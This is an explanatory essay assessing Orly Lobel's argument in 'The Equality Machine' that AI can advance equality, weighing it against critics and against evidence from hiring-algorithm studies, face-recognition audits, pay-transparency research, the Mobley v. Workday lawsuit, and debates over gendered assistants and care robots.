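# Orly Lobel's case that AI can advance equality

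## Lobel's argument and the view it opposes

Orly Lobel, the Warren Distinguished Professor of Law at the University of San Diego, studies employment law and the law of innovation. She also directs the university's Center for Employment and Labor Policy. Her earlier books dealt with what employers may control. In *Talent Wants to Be Free* (2013), she argued that companies and regions do better when workers can leave for a rival and take their skills with them. *You Don't Own Me* (2017) is about the court fight over a designer's ideas between Mattel, the maker of Barbie, and the company behind the Bratz dolls. In her more recent work on artificial intelligence, she argues that people who care about equality should want more of it, properly steered, because the human decisions it would replace are often worse.

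*The Equality Machine* (2022) makes that case for general readers. Lobel argues that nobody will stop technological development but a society can choose its direction, and that digital technology is often better than people at detecting discrimination and correcting old exclusions. The book begins with her daughter's type 1 diabetes and the phone apps that track the girl's blood sugar and insulin pump. Its ten main chapters cover hiring, pay, credit, medicine, media, dating, policing and public benefits.

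The reviews were favorable. *Science* called the book masterful and quoted the line "Progress supersedes perfection". *The Economist* named it among the best books of 2022 and summarized its answer to biased AI as speeding up the technology to fix the defects. *Kirkus* found it "enthusiastic yet measured" and "potentially divisive". Lobel reprints these extracts on her website, so the selection favors the book.

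In an interview for McKinsey's *Author Talks*, Lobel granted that there is "sometimes a lot of truth" in the charge that algorithms do damage, and said that big technology companies hold far too much power over design. But she objects to a conversation about AI that she finds flat and alarmist, and to the laws that result from it.

### The case against the machines

Lobel calls the opposing mood the "techlash". The word first meant the backlash against large technology companies, and she extends it to hostility towards digital technology itself. In *The Law of AI for Good* (2023), a law-review article that directs the book's argument at regulators, she names six books that she thinks the techlash has produced. Four of them make the argument about equality, which is stronger than the label suggests.

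Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who once worked at a hedge fund, gave the view Lobel opposes its best-known form in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016). Models learn from records of past decisions, so if a firm has mostly promoted men, a model that predicts success there will favour men even if nobody programmed it to. O'Neil worries most about models that are at once opaque, widely used and damaging. Applicants cannot contest a score they cannot see, and because many firms may use the same product, one bad score can follow a person from one employer to the next. The score can also be self-fulfilling. Someone who cannot get work falls behind on bills, and the next model treats the unpaid bills as a sign of unreliability.

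In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks looks at who ends up in the data behind three American systems: automated welfare eligibility in Indiana, a ranking of homeless people for housing in Los Angeles, and a risk score for child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The Pennsylvania score drew on records of public services, which poor families use. Richer families pay for private help that doesn't appear in those records, so the county could see far more of a poor family's troubles.

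Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) showed that a Google search for "black girls" had returned pornography near the top, and put much of the blame on a ranking system built around advertising. Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* (2019) coined "the New Jim Code" for tools that reproduce old inequities but that people consider more objective than what came before. Of the four, Benjamin's point is the most awkward for Lobel, because people can recognise a biased manager as a person with opinions, whereas a biased score looks like a measurement, which they tend not to dispute.

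Hartzog (2024), a more recent critic and a law professor at Boston University, doubts that better models would settle the matter. In *Two AI Truths and a Lie*, he cites Lobel among those who think that guardrails will let society take the benefits of AI and limit the harms. He expects companies to take all the data they can and the public to get used to it. The lie in his title is the promise that this is "for our benefit." He accepts that people may well gain something from the tools, but argues that companies have little interest in improving society and that they often use those gains as a pretext for expanding into parts of life that nobody had yet turned into data.

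Lobel answers the charge that AI is opaque by arguing that people are opaque too. *Can We Build an Equality Machine?*, Arnow-Richman's introduction to a symposium on Lobel's book, describes the human mind as the ultimate "black box". People rely on stereotypes they cannot observe in themselves, and they have limited ability to correct themselves. But when a program produces racist output in a trial run, engineers can see the bias, trace it and change it. Arnow-Richman, who teaches employment law at the University of Florida, adds that Lobel's case is conditional on investment, legislation, independent oversight, transparency and accountability.

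The reply works well for an auditor who has access to the program. The auditor can submit the same application thousands of times with only the applicant's sex changed, which nobody can do with a hiring manager. But much of O'Neil's complaint is that vendors keep their models secret from outsiders. The advantage Lobel claims for machines over minds therefore exists only if somebody compels or persuades the owner to give access, so her conditions are an essential part of her argument.

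### Judging a machine against the people it would replace

Lobel's work centres on a comparative test, in which evaluators judge an AI system against the human process it would replace, using the same measures for both. She invokes the Kantian principle that "ought implies can" to argue that regulators should compare a system with what people or machines can now achieve, rather than with an ideal that doesn't exist. A self-driving car that sometimes crashes may still be safer than a human driver, and a regulator who waits for zero crashes accepts the crashes that human drivers cause in the meantime.

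Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply for a job, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. Human screeners and an algorithm separately decide who gets an interview.

| | Group A sent on | Group B sent on | Gap | Qualified people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human screeners | 400 (80%) | 250 (50%) | 30 points | 350 |
| Algorithm | 410 (82%) | 360 (72%) | 10 points | 230 |

The algorithm is biased, since it rejects 28% of qualified people in group B and 18% in group A. But if a rule forbade any tool with a gap between groups, the employer would go back to the human screeners, who reject half of the qualified people in group B. Another 110 qualified people in group B and 10 in group A would then lose interviews. The comparative test would allow the algorithm, and on these numbers it is hard to see how anyone who cares about group B could object.

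With slightly different numbers, the test no longer gives a clear answer. Suppose another algorithm sends on 480 people from group A and 300 from group B. Both groups do better than they did with the human screeners, and the number of people wrongly rejected falls to 220, lower than in either row of the table, but the gap between the groups grows to 36 points. Whether this algorithm is an improvement depends on whether one cares about the gap or about the number of people wrongly rejected. Lobel asks for "consistent principles, metrics, and standards" on both sides of the comparison, but this requirement does not determine which metric to use.

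O'Neil's point about scale is a more serious objection. Suppose that a qualified person from group B applies to three employers. If each employer has its own human screeners, and they err independently, the chance that all three reject the person is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If all three buy the first algorithm and it judges the person the same way each time, the chance is 28%. The fairer screener has then more than doubled the share of qualified people in group B who get no interview anywhere. The true difference would be smaller, because real screeners share many of the same prejudices and so do not err independently. Still, the comparison has to cover the whole market in which a tool will operate, because a test at one firm can correctly show an improvement while outcomes across the market get worse.

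### Six fallacies

*The Law of AI for Good* lists six mistakes that Lobel finds repeatedly in debates about AI. She traces most of them to a failure to compare. She treats the human/machine double standard, which is the demand for perfection in the example above, as the most important.

She also objects to treating AI as fixed. In her view, critics point to a system that failed once and conclude that the technology fails, even though engineers can retrain it, correct it or combine several algorithms so that they check one another. She also complains that writers keep retelling a handful of stories, including the one about the hiring tool Amazon scrapped, long after they have stopped including the details. Critics make a related mistake when they argue that tools against hate speech do not work because hate speech persists online, without asking whether those tools are widely used.

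The mistake Lobel illustrates best is ignoring scarcity. Headlines report that a program reads chest scans about as well as two trained radiologists working together, or slightly worse, but most patients will never have two radiologists read their scan. For a clinic with no specialist, the relevant comparison is between the program and a long wait.

People also mind a loss more than they welcome an equal gain, which psychologists call loss aversion. Journalists ask whether a screening algorithm is accurate enough but hardly ever ask why a regulator has not yet approved one. Lobel notes that the draft of the EU's AI Act considered the risks of using AI but not the risks of leaving a better system unused. She is right about the asymmetry, though it is not always irrational. The people harmed by a new system's errors are often not the people who benefit from it, and the law has long treated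 causing a harm as worse than failing to confer a benefit. A cost-benefit analysis that adds up everyone's gains and losses leaves out both considerations.

The charge of adopt-or-ban thinking fits some targets, such as San Francisco, which banned its own agencies from using face recognition in 2019. Lobel would have preferred rules on the data and on misuse. The charge is weaker against the laws she mainly writes about. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, a bill in Congress, took what she herself calls a risk-regulation approach, which treats AI mainly as a source of harms to assess and reduce. She also cites Margot Kaminski, a law professor who describes both American and European regulators as managing risk and contrasts this with a precautionary approach that would limit or ban AI. Risk regulation may be lopsided, as Lobel argues, but it is already an option between adopting AI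 and banning it.

Finally, Lobel rejects the assumption that AI always harms the most vulnerable people most. She writes that her own research finds that adoption often "supports, or can support, the goals of equality", a claim that includes potential benefits as well as actual ones. Eubanks described three systems that harmed poor people, and Lobel describes others that help or might help. This is a disagreement about facts, and calling one side a fallacy does not settle it. Her argument does establish that critics have to show harm case by case, but the same requirement applies to anyone who promises benefits.

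### The Federal Trade Commission's report

Lobel's main example is a report that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection and competition agency, sent to Congress in June 2022. Congress had asked whether and how AI could identify, remove or otherwise deal with a long list of online harms, and what policies and laws could "advance the adoption and use of AI" for that purpose. In a report of about eighty pages, the FTC advised Congress to "generally steer clear" of laws that require or pressure companies to use AI to detect harmful content. It called the tools "rudimentary" and warned that they can discriminate.

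Lobel calls the middle of the report a "treasure trove" of useful applications, which she says the introduction and recommendations ignore. In her view, the agency never asks how the tools compare with human moderators, who are scarce, make mistakes and suffer from looking at terrible images all day. It also treats the survival of hate speech as a sign that the tools fail. It sees an arms race between platforms and abusers and concludes that government should stay out, while she thinks government should try to win it. She also cites commissioner Noah Phillips, the dissenter in the 4–1 vote, who said that the report "reads as a general indictment of the technology itself" and that the agency had not consulted outside experts as Congress asked.

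The agency saw its report differently. Khan (2022), in *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan Regarding Combatting Online Harms Through Innovation*, called it "nuanced" and thanked the staff for extensive interviews with stakeholders, including government partners. Lawyers who summarised the report for JD Supra noted that it finds AI effective where detection needs no context, as with child pornography and the sale of illegal goods. The agency's official position was also milder than a general indictment. Hendrix (2022), in *FTC Issues Report On Using AI to Address Online Harms*, quotes Samuel Levine, then head of the agency's consumer-protection bureau, warning against relying on AI alone: "nobody should treat AI as the solution".

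Lobel's criticism of the main omission is fair. Congress asked how to advance the use of AI, and an answer made up mostly of reasons for caution leaves half the question unanswered. The description "rudimentary" is also of little use to a legislator without a comparison with human moderation, and that June 2022 judgment needs rechecking before anyone relies on it now.

Lobel is less fair about the FTC's recommendation. The agency advised against legal pressure to use AI, but companies remained free to use it. One reason it gave was that platforms under pressure to remove content quickly will also take down lawful speech, and laws that create this pressure may violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. That reason would hold even if every moderator were human. Lobel quotes the passage but moves on to her list of fallacies without answering it.

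### Face recognition as a test

Lobel complains that critics treat AI as fixed. If she is right, error rates that shocked people some years ago should have fallen. Her example is the work of Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT. Buolamwini's 2018 paper with Timnit Gebru, *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

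On that same task, the prediction came true quickly. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that all three companies had released new versions that lowered error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. They also tested programs from two companies that the first study had not named, and found that Amazon's misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%. The technology improved, as Lobel would expect, but the firms that improved most were the ones a critic had publicly embarrassed, which fits badly with the view that the techlash is an obstacle to better AI.

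Police and border agencies want programs that recognise who someone is, which is a different task from guessing their sex. The main tests of recognition come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of ‘bias’ in facial biometrics* noted that NIST, in its 2019 report, urged caution in drawing conclusions from studies like Buolamwini's but confirmed that many recognition programs also differed in accuracy between groups. NIST found that the rate of false positives, where the program matches photos of two different people, often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The rate of false negatives, where it fails to match two photos of the same person, usually varied by a factor of less than 3.

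The recent figures are in NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), last updated that December. NIST has no data on skin colour, so it uses country of birth as a rough stand-in for ethnicity. The test compares about 858,000 good-quality application photos with about 728,000 border-crossing photos on file, and counts how often a person who is not on file matches somebody who is. NIST cites a false-positive rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women, and one about 19 times as high for West African women. With another program, every group's rate is within three times that of East European women.

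These ratios need some care because a group with more people on file has more chances of a false match. The file holds 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. For a program that simply compares the new photo with each face in turn, a rough correction for group size would cut the East Asian gap from 200-fold to about 60 and raise the West African gap from 19 to about 50. Some programs do not search this way, and NIST warns that the raw rates do not carry over to other files of photos. But an uneven file cannot explain gaps of this size.

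How false matches become more common in some groups is fairly well understood. A program gives each pair of photos a similarity score and declares a match above some threshold. The threshold is the same for everybody, because the program usually can't adjust it to the person in the picture. If pairs of unrelated East Asian women get higher scores than pairs of unrelated East European women, the same threshold will produce more false matches among East Asian women, even with perfect photographs. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives one possible cause of such differences, which is that the training data included too few faces from a group. A 2022 NIST talk supports this explanation, reporting that some Chinese programs made more false matches among Europeans. Differences between the sexes are harder to explain. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) says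 researchers agree that recognition is less accurate for women, who often have more false matches and more missed matches.

Lobel is right that "face recognition is biased" is too blunt. The size of the gap varies by program, and a careful buyer can find one where it is small. But not every product has improved, and the programs with very large gaps were still on the government's list seven years after *Gender Shades*. Better programs also don't protect people in shops that use worse ones. In December 2023 the FTC barred Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, from using face recognition for five years, after a system in its stores produced thousands of false matches.

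## Does AI make hiring and pay fairer?

Lobel expects software to help at several points in working life. Recruiting tools can reach applicants a recruiter would not have thought of, and they can apply one standard to everybody, which tired or prejudiced people do not. Lobel's general claim that software can detect discrimination also applies to pay, because software can search a payroll for unexplained gaps between men and women.

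Lobel's view that human hiring is biased is well supported. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent more than 83,000 invented applications to 108 of the largest American companies and varied the names at random. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost. Companies with more centralised recruiting tended to have smaller gaps, which fits Lobel's belief in consistent procedures. However, a central personnel office can provide consistency without AI.

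### Amazon's hiring tool

In *Amazon Scraps Secret AI Recruiting Tool That Showed Bias Against Women* (2018), the Reuters reporter Jeffrey Dastin described Amazon programs that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Engineers had trained the programs on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had noticed that the ratings for technical jobs favoured men. The programs marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. The engineers made the programs treat those terms neutrally but could not rule out that they would disadvantage women in other ways. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

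Lobel points out that Amazon tested the tool for bias and never deployed it, which retellings often omit. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), for example, mention in *Hiring as Exploration* that Amazon was "widely criticized for using" such an algorithm. The Reuters report mostly supports Lobel, since Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. But Dastin's sources said that recruiters had looked at its recommendations when searching for new staff, though they never relied on them alone, and Amazon did not dispute this. "Never deployed" is therefore a slight overstatement. Amazon did find the bias, as Lobel would expect, but the public learned of it only because five people spoke anonymously to a reporter.

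### One pile of CVs, two algorithms

Li and colleagues tested whether a hiring algorithm has to favour the groups that a company already hires. They obtained 88,666 applications that a large American company received between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on the CV alone. The economists used the earlier applications to build two algorithms, then worked out which of the later applicants each would have invited to interview.

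The standard algorithm used supervised learning, the method behind most hiring software. It learned which kinds of applicant the company had hired and picked the new applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired for interviews. The exploring algorithm added a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose a graduate of a familiar university and a graduate of an unfamiliar one both have a predicted 10% chance of getting the job. The company has interviewed hundreds of people like the first graduate, so the true figure for that graduate is probably between 8% and 12%. It has interviewed few like the second, so the range is wider, probably 2% to 18%. The exploring algorithm ranks people by the top of the range, so it picks the second graduate and uses the result of the interview to improve its later predictions.

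| | Black and Hispanic share of interviews | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. The exploring algorithm beat the recruiters on both measures, and both algorithms raised the share of women. This strongly supports Lobel's view that a company can hire better people and diversify its workforce at once. But the standard algorithm, which cut the Black and Hispanic share by more than half, is the kind vendors sell. Li and colleagues found no report of a firm using the exploring kind to hire.

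The figures are limited because they come from old records. Nobody knows how applicants whom the recruiters turned away would have done in an interview, so the economists estimated this from similar applicants who got one. They also defined success as being hired by the company's own staff. If those interviewers were prejudiced, an algorithm that predicts their decisions well has partly learned their prejudice. Li and colleagues had job ratings and promotions for only a small group of hires. These data also supported the main result, but they were much weaker evidence.

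### AI interviewers

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) used a stronger design because they assigned real applicants at random. The recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. Applicants who passed a first screening spoke to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or whichever of the two they preferred. Human recruiters then made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test.

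Of the applicants assigned to the AI interviewer, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a person. The firm's recruiters had predicted that AI interviews would lead to fewer offers. Applicants assigned to the AI were also 17% more likely to start the job and stay for at least a month. In a survey, 3.30% of them reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those assigned to a person. When applicants were given a choice, 78% chose the AI.

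In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) attribute the gain to the consistency of the AI's interviews. Recruiters interview in different ways, so some of the difference between two applicants comes from their interviewers. The AI's interviews varied less. The new hires were also no less productive. Their explanation is close to what Lobel says about consistent screening, but the AI only asked the questions and people still chose whom to hire, so the experiment cannot show whether an AI would choose fairly. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they would not talk to a machine, and the AI had technical trouble in 7% of cases. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG.

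### Language models that read CVs

Employers can now also ask a general-purpose language model to score a CV. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Jiafu An, Difang Huang and colleagues had five such models score about 361,000 CVs with randomised identities. The models scored women higher than equally qualified men and Black men lower than comparable candidates. The researchers estimate that these differences could change a person's chance of a job by 1 to 3 percentage points, which is about the size of the racial gap that Kline and colleagues found among human employers. The two studies measure different things, but for Black men these models were no clear improvement on human employers.

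The result also does not carry over to other models, or even to other instructions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that models which looked fair in a simple test produced gaps of up to 12% in interview rates once the prompt described a real company and told the model to be selective. The gaps favoured Black and female candidates. Lobel is right that engineers can measure such biases and try to remove them, but they would have to test the model again each time an employer changed the prompt.

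An overall average can also hide gaps. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes an audit of about 497,000 records from a partly automated public employment system, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. The audit found that groups were equal overall, but it also found disparities by age, by salary and for people who belonged to more than one disadvantaged group.

### When many employers buy the same program

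When many decision-makers rely on the same system, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. O'Neil's worry about scale applies here. Suppose 100 qualified people each apply to five employers, and every employer wrongly rejects 20 of them. If the employers err independently, about 67 people receive at least one rejection, and almost nobody receives all five. If the employers all use the same program in the same way, they all reject the same 20 people. Each employer's error rate is 20% in both cases, so the average error rate doesn't show the difference.

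How independently human employers make decisions is an empirical question. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) points out that managers with the same social biases will wrongly reject similar people. But *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) reanalyzed the data of Kline and colleagues and found that the share of applicants rejected by every employer was very close to what independent decisions would produce. It also tracked real applicants across companies that used pymetrics, a vendor of hiring assessments. Forty-two of the vendor's models each screened applicants for several companies, so an applicant rejected by one company was automatically rejected by any other that used the same model. The human evidence comes from invented applicants, whose CVs contain few of the real weaknesses that might put off every recruiter. Even so, it suggests that someone wrongly rejected by one employer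 has a fair chance with the next, and that a shared program can take that chance away.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) disputes this. If firms fill a fixed number of jobs and each takes the best remaining candidate on a shared ranking, someone the first firm passes over can still be hired by the third. The same number of people may end up without work whether or not the firms share an algorithm, though probably different people. This is a good reply to the claim that monoculture destroys jobs. It is a weaker reply to the concern about a candidate whom the shared program has misjudged, since every firm will rank that person too low. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's view that such exclusion is unfair even if the program is accurate overall.

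In *Reply to the Dream Team*, Lobel asks for a "dynamic comparative lens", which means comparing how easily people can detect each system's flaws and how far each system can improve. On that view, a hiring program shared by many employers has an advantage, because the vendor can correct it for every customer at once, while retraining thousands of managers takes time. But somebody has to notice the error first. An employer sees only its own applicants, so it can't count the people whom every employer has rejected. A comparison that included this number would need records from many employers, and the vendor is most likely to have them.

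### *Mobley v. Workday*

The main American lawsuit over hiring software shows how hard it is for applicants to get such evidence. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software handles job applications for other companies, alleging that its screening discriminated by race, age and disability. Discrimination suits over hiring usually target the employer. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court refused to treat Workday as an employment agency but accepted that it could be an "agent" of its customers, because they had plausibly given it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

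The case has since grown. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for people aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. In June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), Lin ruled that California's discrimination law could cover applicants in other states because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. She also let a disability claim go ahead, based on the allegation that the software can penalise gaps in employment that indicate illness. Workday calls the allegations false and says its tools assess only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

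More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up that group and refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes. Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority of them, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also says that applicants describe the same rejections and unanswered applications from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is on March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

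If Workday is right about those 500 employers, many of the plaintiffs are blaming software for decisions that people made. But its filing also shows how little applicants can find out. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained in the case contains no ages. Lobel argues that bias is easier to find in a program than in a mind, but that has not yet helped these plaintiffs much, more than three years after Mobley sued.

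Better data might not be enough. According to HR Dive, Workday argues that the federal age-discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact, which is when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Two federal appeals courts have read the law the same way. If Workday's argument prevailed in this case, an older applicant could prove that a program rejected people over 40 at twice the usual rate and still lose the federal age claim for lack of proof that anyone intended this.

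### Who knows what everyone earns

In *Knowledge Pays*, a 2020 article in the *Columbia Law Review*, Lobel argues that equal-pay law has failed in large part because employers know what they pay everyone, while workers seldom know what their colleagues earn. A woman who doesn't know that a male colleague earns more has no reason to complain and no evidence to show a court.

Employers also used to ask applicants about their previous pay, and basing offers on the answers carried old pay gaps into new jobs. Suppose a woman earns $54,000 and a man earns $60,000 for the same work, and both move to a company that offers 10% above the last salary. She now gets $59,400 and he gets $66,000, so the gap has grown from $6,000 to $6,600 even though the new employer applied the same rule to both.

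Lobel describes a wave of state laws that give employers less information about workers' past pay and workers more information about what others earn. They stop employers from asking about past pay, protect workers who compare salaries, and make employers justify paying people differently for comparable work. Websites where workers share their salaries and software that searches a company's payroll for gaps also help expose unequal pay, without a legal mandate. She expects ongoing disclosure to achieve more than rules that cover only hiring. Little of this needs AI, since a salary website is mostly a database and the laws do at least as much as the software.

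Disclosure narrows the pay gap between men and women. A 2006 Danish law required companies above a certain size to report pay by sex. Morten Bennedsen, Elena Simintzi and colleagues (2022) found in *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?* that the law reduced the gap by about 2 percentage points, or 13%, mainly because men's pay rose more slowly.

American laws that protect workers who ask about each other's pay lowered wages by about 2% overall, according to a study by the economists Zoë Cullen and Bobak Pakzad-Hurson. An employer that gives one person a raise knows that the others will hear of it and ask for the same, so it bargains harder with everyone. Microeconomic Insights' *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency* reports that pay fell by 4% among college-educated workers, who have more individual bargaining power, and hardly at all in unionised occupations. The economists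 warn against concluding that pay information is bad for workers, because they studied disclosure inside a firm and expect information about what other firms pay to work differently. The salary-sharing sites Lobel likes may therefore help workers more than laws that only let colleagues compare pay.

### Class and the contractors on Fiverr

The sharpest criticism of Lobel's treatment of work comes from Bodie, a sympathetic reader and law professor at the University of Minnesota. In *Dreams and Dystopia*, he describes *The Equality Machine* as two books in one, an optimistic book and a darker one about discriminatory hiring algorithms, revenge porn and medicine that treats male patients as the default. He finds the evidence for the darker book so overwhelming that it gets "harder and harder to keep pace with Lobel's optimism." He thinks that data reflects culture and that technical fixes alone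 cannot win a cultural fight.

Lobel could answer that a list of harms does not show that people would do less harm without the technology. In several of Bodie's examples, such as revenge porn, people commit the harm themselves. But Bodie is right that her hopeful examples often involve individual researchers or entrepreneurs, while the harms she documents are already widespread.

He also objects that she concentrates on race, sex and sexual orientation and leaves class "somewhat in the shadows." She notes that men and women earn different amounts on Fiverr, a website where freelancers sell services such as design, but she does not object to the company's treatment of these workers as independent contractors. She was a policy consultant to Fiverr. The omission matters even for sex equality, because the main federal laws against sex discrimination in pay and hiring protect employees. A contractor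 who finds that she earns less than men for the same work usually cannot use them.

Lobel says Bodie "fairly asks" whether her idea of equality goes far enough. She says the book sets out her social democratic values but deliberately leaves some choices open, because societies can reasonably disagree about them. She also quotes her own criticism of American civil rights law for favouring civil liberties over "socioeconomic welfare". Her reply does not mention Fiverr or contractors.

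Lobel had already written about the subject at length. In *The Law of the Platform* (2016), she presented companies such as Uber and Airbnb as challengers to protected industries, and urged regulators to distinguish between rules that protect the public and rules that protect incumbents. In *The Gig Economy & the Future of Employment and Labor Law* (2017), she turned to the workers and proposed four reforms that could operate together: simplifying the test for who counts as an employee, extending some protections to all workers, writing special rules for workers who fall between employee and contractor, and detaching some social benefits from employment. Bodie's complaint therefore holds for the passage on Fiverr but not for Lobel's work as a whole. Extending some protections to all workers could protect a designer on Fiverr against unequal pay, however the company classified her.

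## Gendered assistants, care robots and labels that say "AI"

In the later chapters of *The Equality Machine*, Lobel turns to machines that talk to people or look like them. If voice assistants always take orders in a woman's voice, they repeat an old idea about who should take orders, even though they don't reject anyone for a job. In Marketplace's *Should robots have a gender or ethnicity?*, the roboticist Ayanna Howard argues that people who speak sharply to female-voiced assistants begin to treat human assistants the same way.

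Lobel also objects to female defaults, but she thinks designers can change them much faster than a culture can change its habits. Her main example is Google, which added a menu of male and female voices to its home assistant in 2018. It later labelled the voices by colour instead of by male and female names, and began to assign the default at random.

The random default probably matters more than the menu, since many people never change a setting. Suppose 90 out of 100 owners keep the voice they get and the other 10 choose male and female voices in equal numbers. Then 95 assistants will sound female if the default is female, compared with about 50 if it is random.

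Some designers have tried to avoid giving their machines a gender. Copenhagen Pride, a Danish LGBTQ+ organisation, helped create Q, a voice pitched between 145 and 175 hertz, which listeners tend to hear as neither male nor female. But people readily assign a gender anyway. The Japanese company SoftBank insists that its robot Pepper is gender neutral, yet Schiebinger (2019), a historian of science at Stanford, noticed that the company's website called the robot "he".

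Companies can also change the words a machine produces. Google Translate learned from texts on the web, where male pronouns were about twice as common as female ones, and its translations then added more male pronouns to the web. In 2018 Google began to offer both a feminine and a masculine translation for some words. But when Lobel tried ten occupations in Hebrew in 2021, only "nurse", "caretaker" and "nursery teacher" came out female. The engineers had known about the problem for at least three years by then, so a company that can fix a bias quickly may still take years to do it.

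Female voices also remain in use. *Susan Dominus Sounds off on Technology's Gendered Voice* (HOLO, May 2025) quotes the journalist describing the usual voice of new technology as that of "a perfect helper, pleasant, unflappable, immune to insults".

It is harder to establish whether a different voice would change how people treat women. Lobel describes an experiment in which people who drove a self-driving car with a name, a gender and a voice trusted it more than people whose car had none of these. They were also calmer in an accident and blamed the car less when another driver had caused it. But the researchers added all three features together, so the effect of gender alone is unknown, and they did not measure attitudes to women. The experiment does suggest that companies can gain by making machines seem human, so a company whose customers trust a particular voice may not want to replace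 it for the sake of equality.

### Sex robots

The stereotypes are crudest in sex robots. *It's Time to Talk About Sex Tech* (Lobel, 2022) describes an industry that has promised much more than it has delivered. In 2010, an American company announced a $10,000 robot called Roxxxy, but nobody ever owned one. When Lobel wrote, the robots on show were mostly dolls with a chatbot's voice and a few sensors.

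The lawyer Sinziana Gutiu argues that a sex robot that cannot say no will encourage men to rape women, and the anthropologist Kathleen Richardson has campaigned for a ban. Lobel finds their fears hard to dispute in a society that is still so unequal, but she opposes a ban and would rather change how the robots are designed. A robot could shut down unless its user did something like ask for consent, and sensors could detect violent handling. Designers could also give the robots more abstract shapes instead of making them look like women.

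Lobel acknowledges the objection that a machine programmed to agree has not consented to anything. A user might also learn to think of consent as a procedure for switching on a body. Lobel calls for research on this and on the possible benefits, such as company for people whose disabilities keep them from finding a partner, or a fall in sex trafficking. She cites no data on how owning a sex robot affects the way men treat women, so her case against a ban rests mainly on potential benefits.

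### Robots that keep people company

Lobel is more hopeful about robots in care and teaching. The book discusses Cynthia Breazeal, who directs the Personal Robots Group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and founded Jibo, a company that made a talking robot for the home. In *Designing Social Robots for Older Adults* (2019), Breazeal, Ostrowski and colleagues argue that such robots can help older people feel connected, manage chronic illness and keep healthy habits. They cite a six-week study of people trying to manage their weight at home, in which a robot coach kept participants more engaged and won more trust than a computer version of the same coach. Because the study compared two machines, it doesn't show whether the robot would do better than a human visitor.

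Breazeal presents her robots as additions to human staff. According to UVA Darden's *The Rise of Social Robots*, she accepts that children learn best from the individual attention of real people, but thinks a robot could help a teacher with an overcrowded class. Her team designed Tega, a furry red robot, as a learning companion. Another robot, Huggable, calmed anxious children at Boston Children's Hospital. A hospital specialist was still operating Huggable remotely when Electronic Design's *If we can be emotionally attached to lamps* appeared, so it probably saved little staff time.

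Tamir and Kenneth, in *On the Need For (and Difficulties of) Reaching A “Mature Position” About AI*, find Lobel's picture of care robots too optimistic. The two legal scholars agree with her that policy should weigh the risks of inaction as well as those of action, and that robots can lift patients' spirits, get them talking to one another and relieve overworked carers. Philosophers often object that a robot's affection is fake, but Tamir and Kenneth are more concerned about the people who give care. Looking after someone can teach empathy and hold a society together. A country that gives this work to robots may lose those benefits, along with the chance to rethink how it organises care. They suggest that people should perhaps do more of the caring, or that voters should at least debate the question.

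This objection exposes a difficulty in Lobel's comparative test. In an understaffed home where residents sit alone for most of the day, a robot that chats is probably an improvement, but it may be no better than hiring another carer. Lobel wants regulators to compare a machine with what is achievable now, and that may well include more staff if a government will pay for them. A test that measures only the residents' moods would also miss any effect on the people who care for them. Social Europe's *Robots in social care* goes further, calling optimism about care robots "a symptom of the care crisis", which it traces to the low value society puts on care work.

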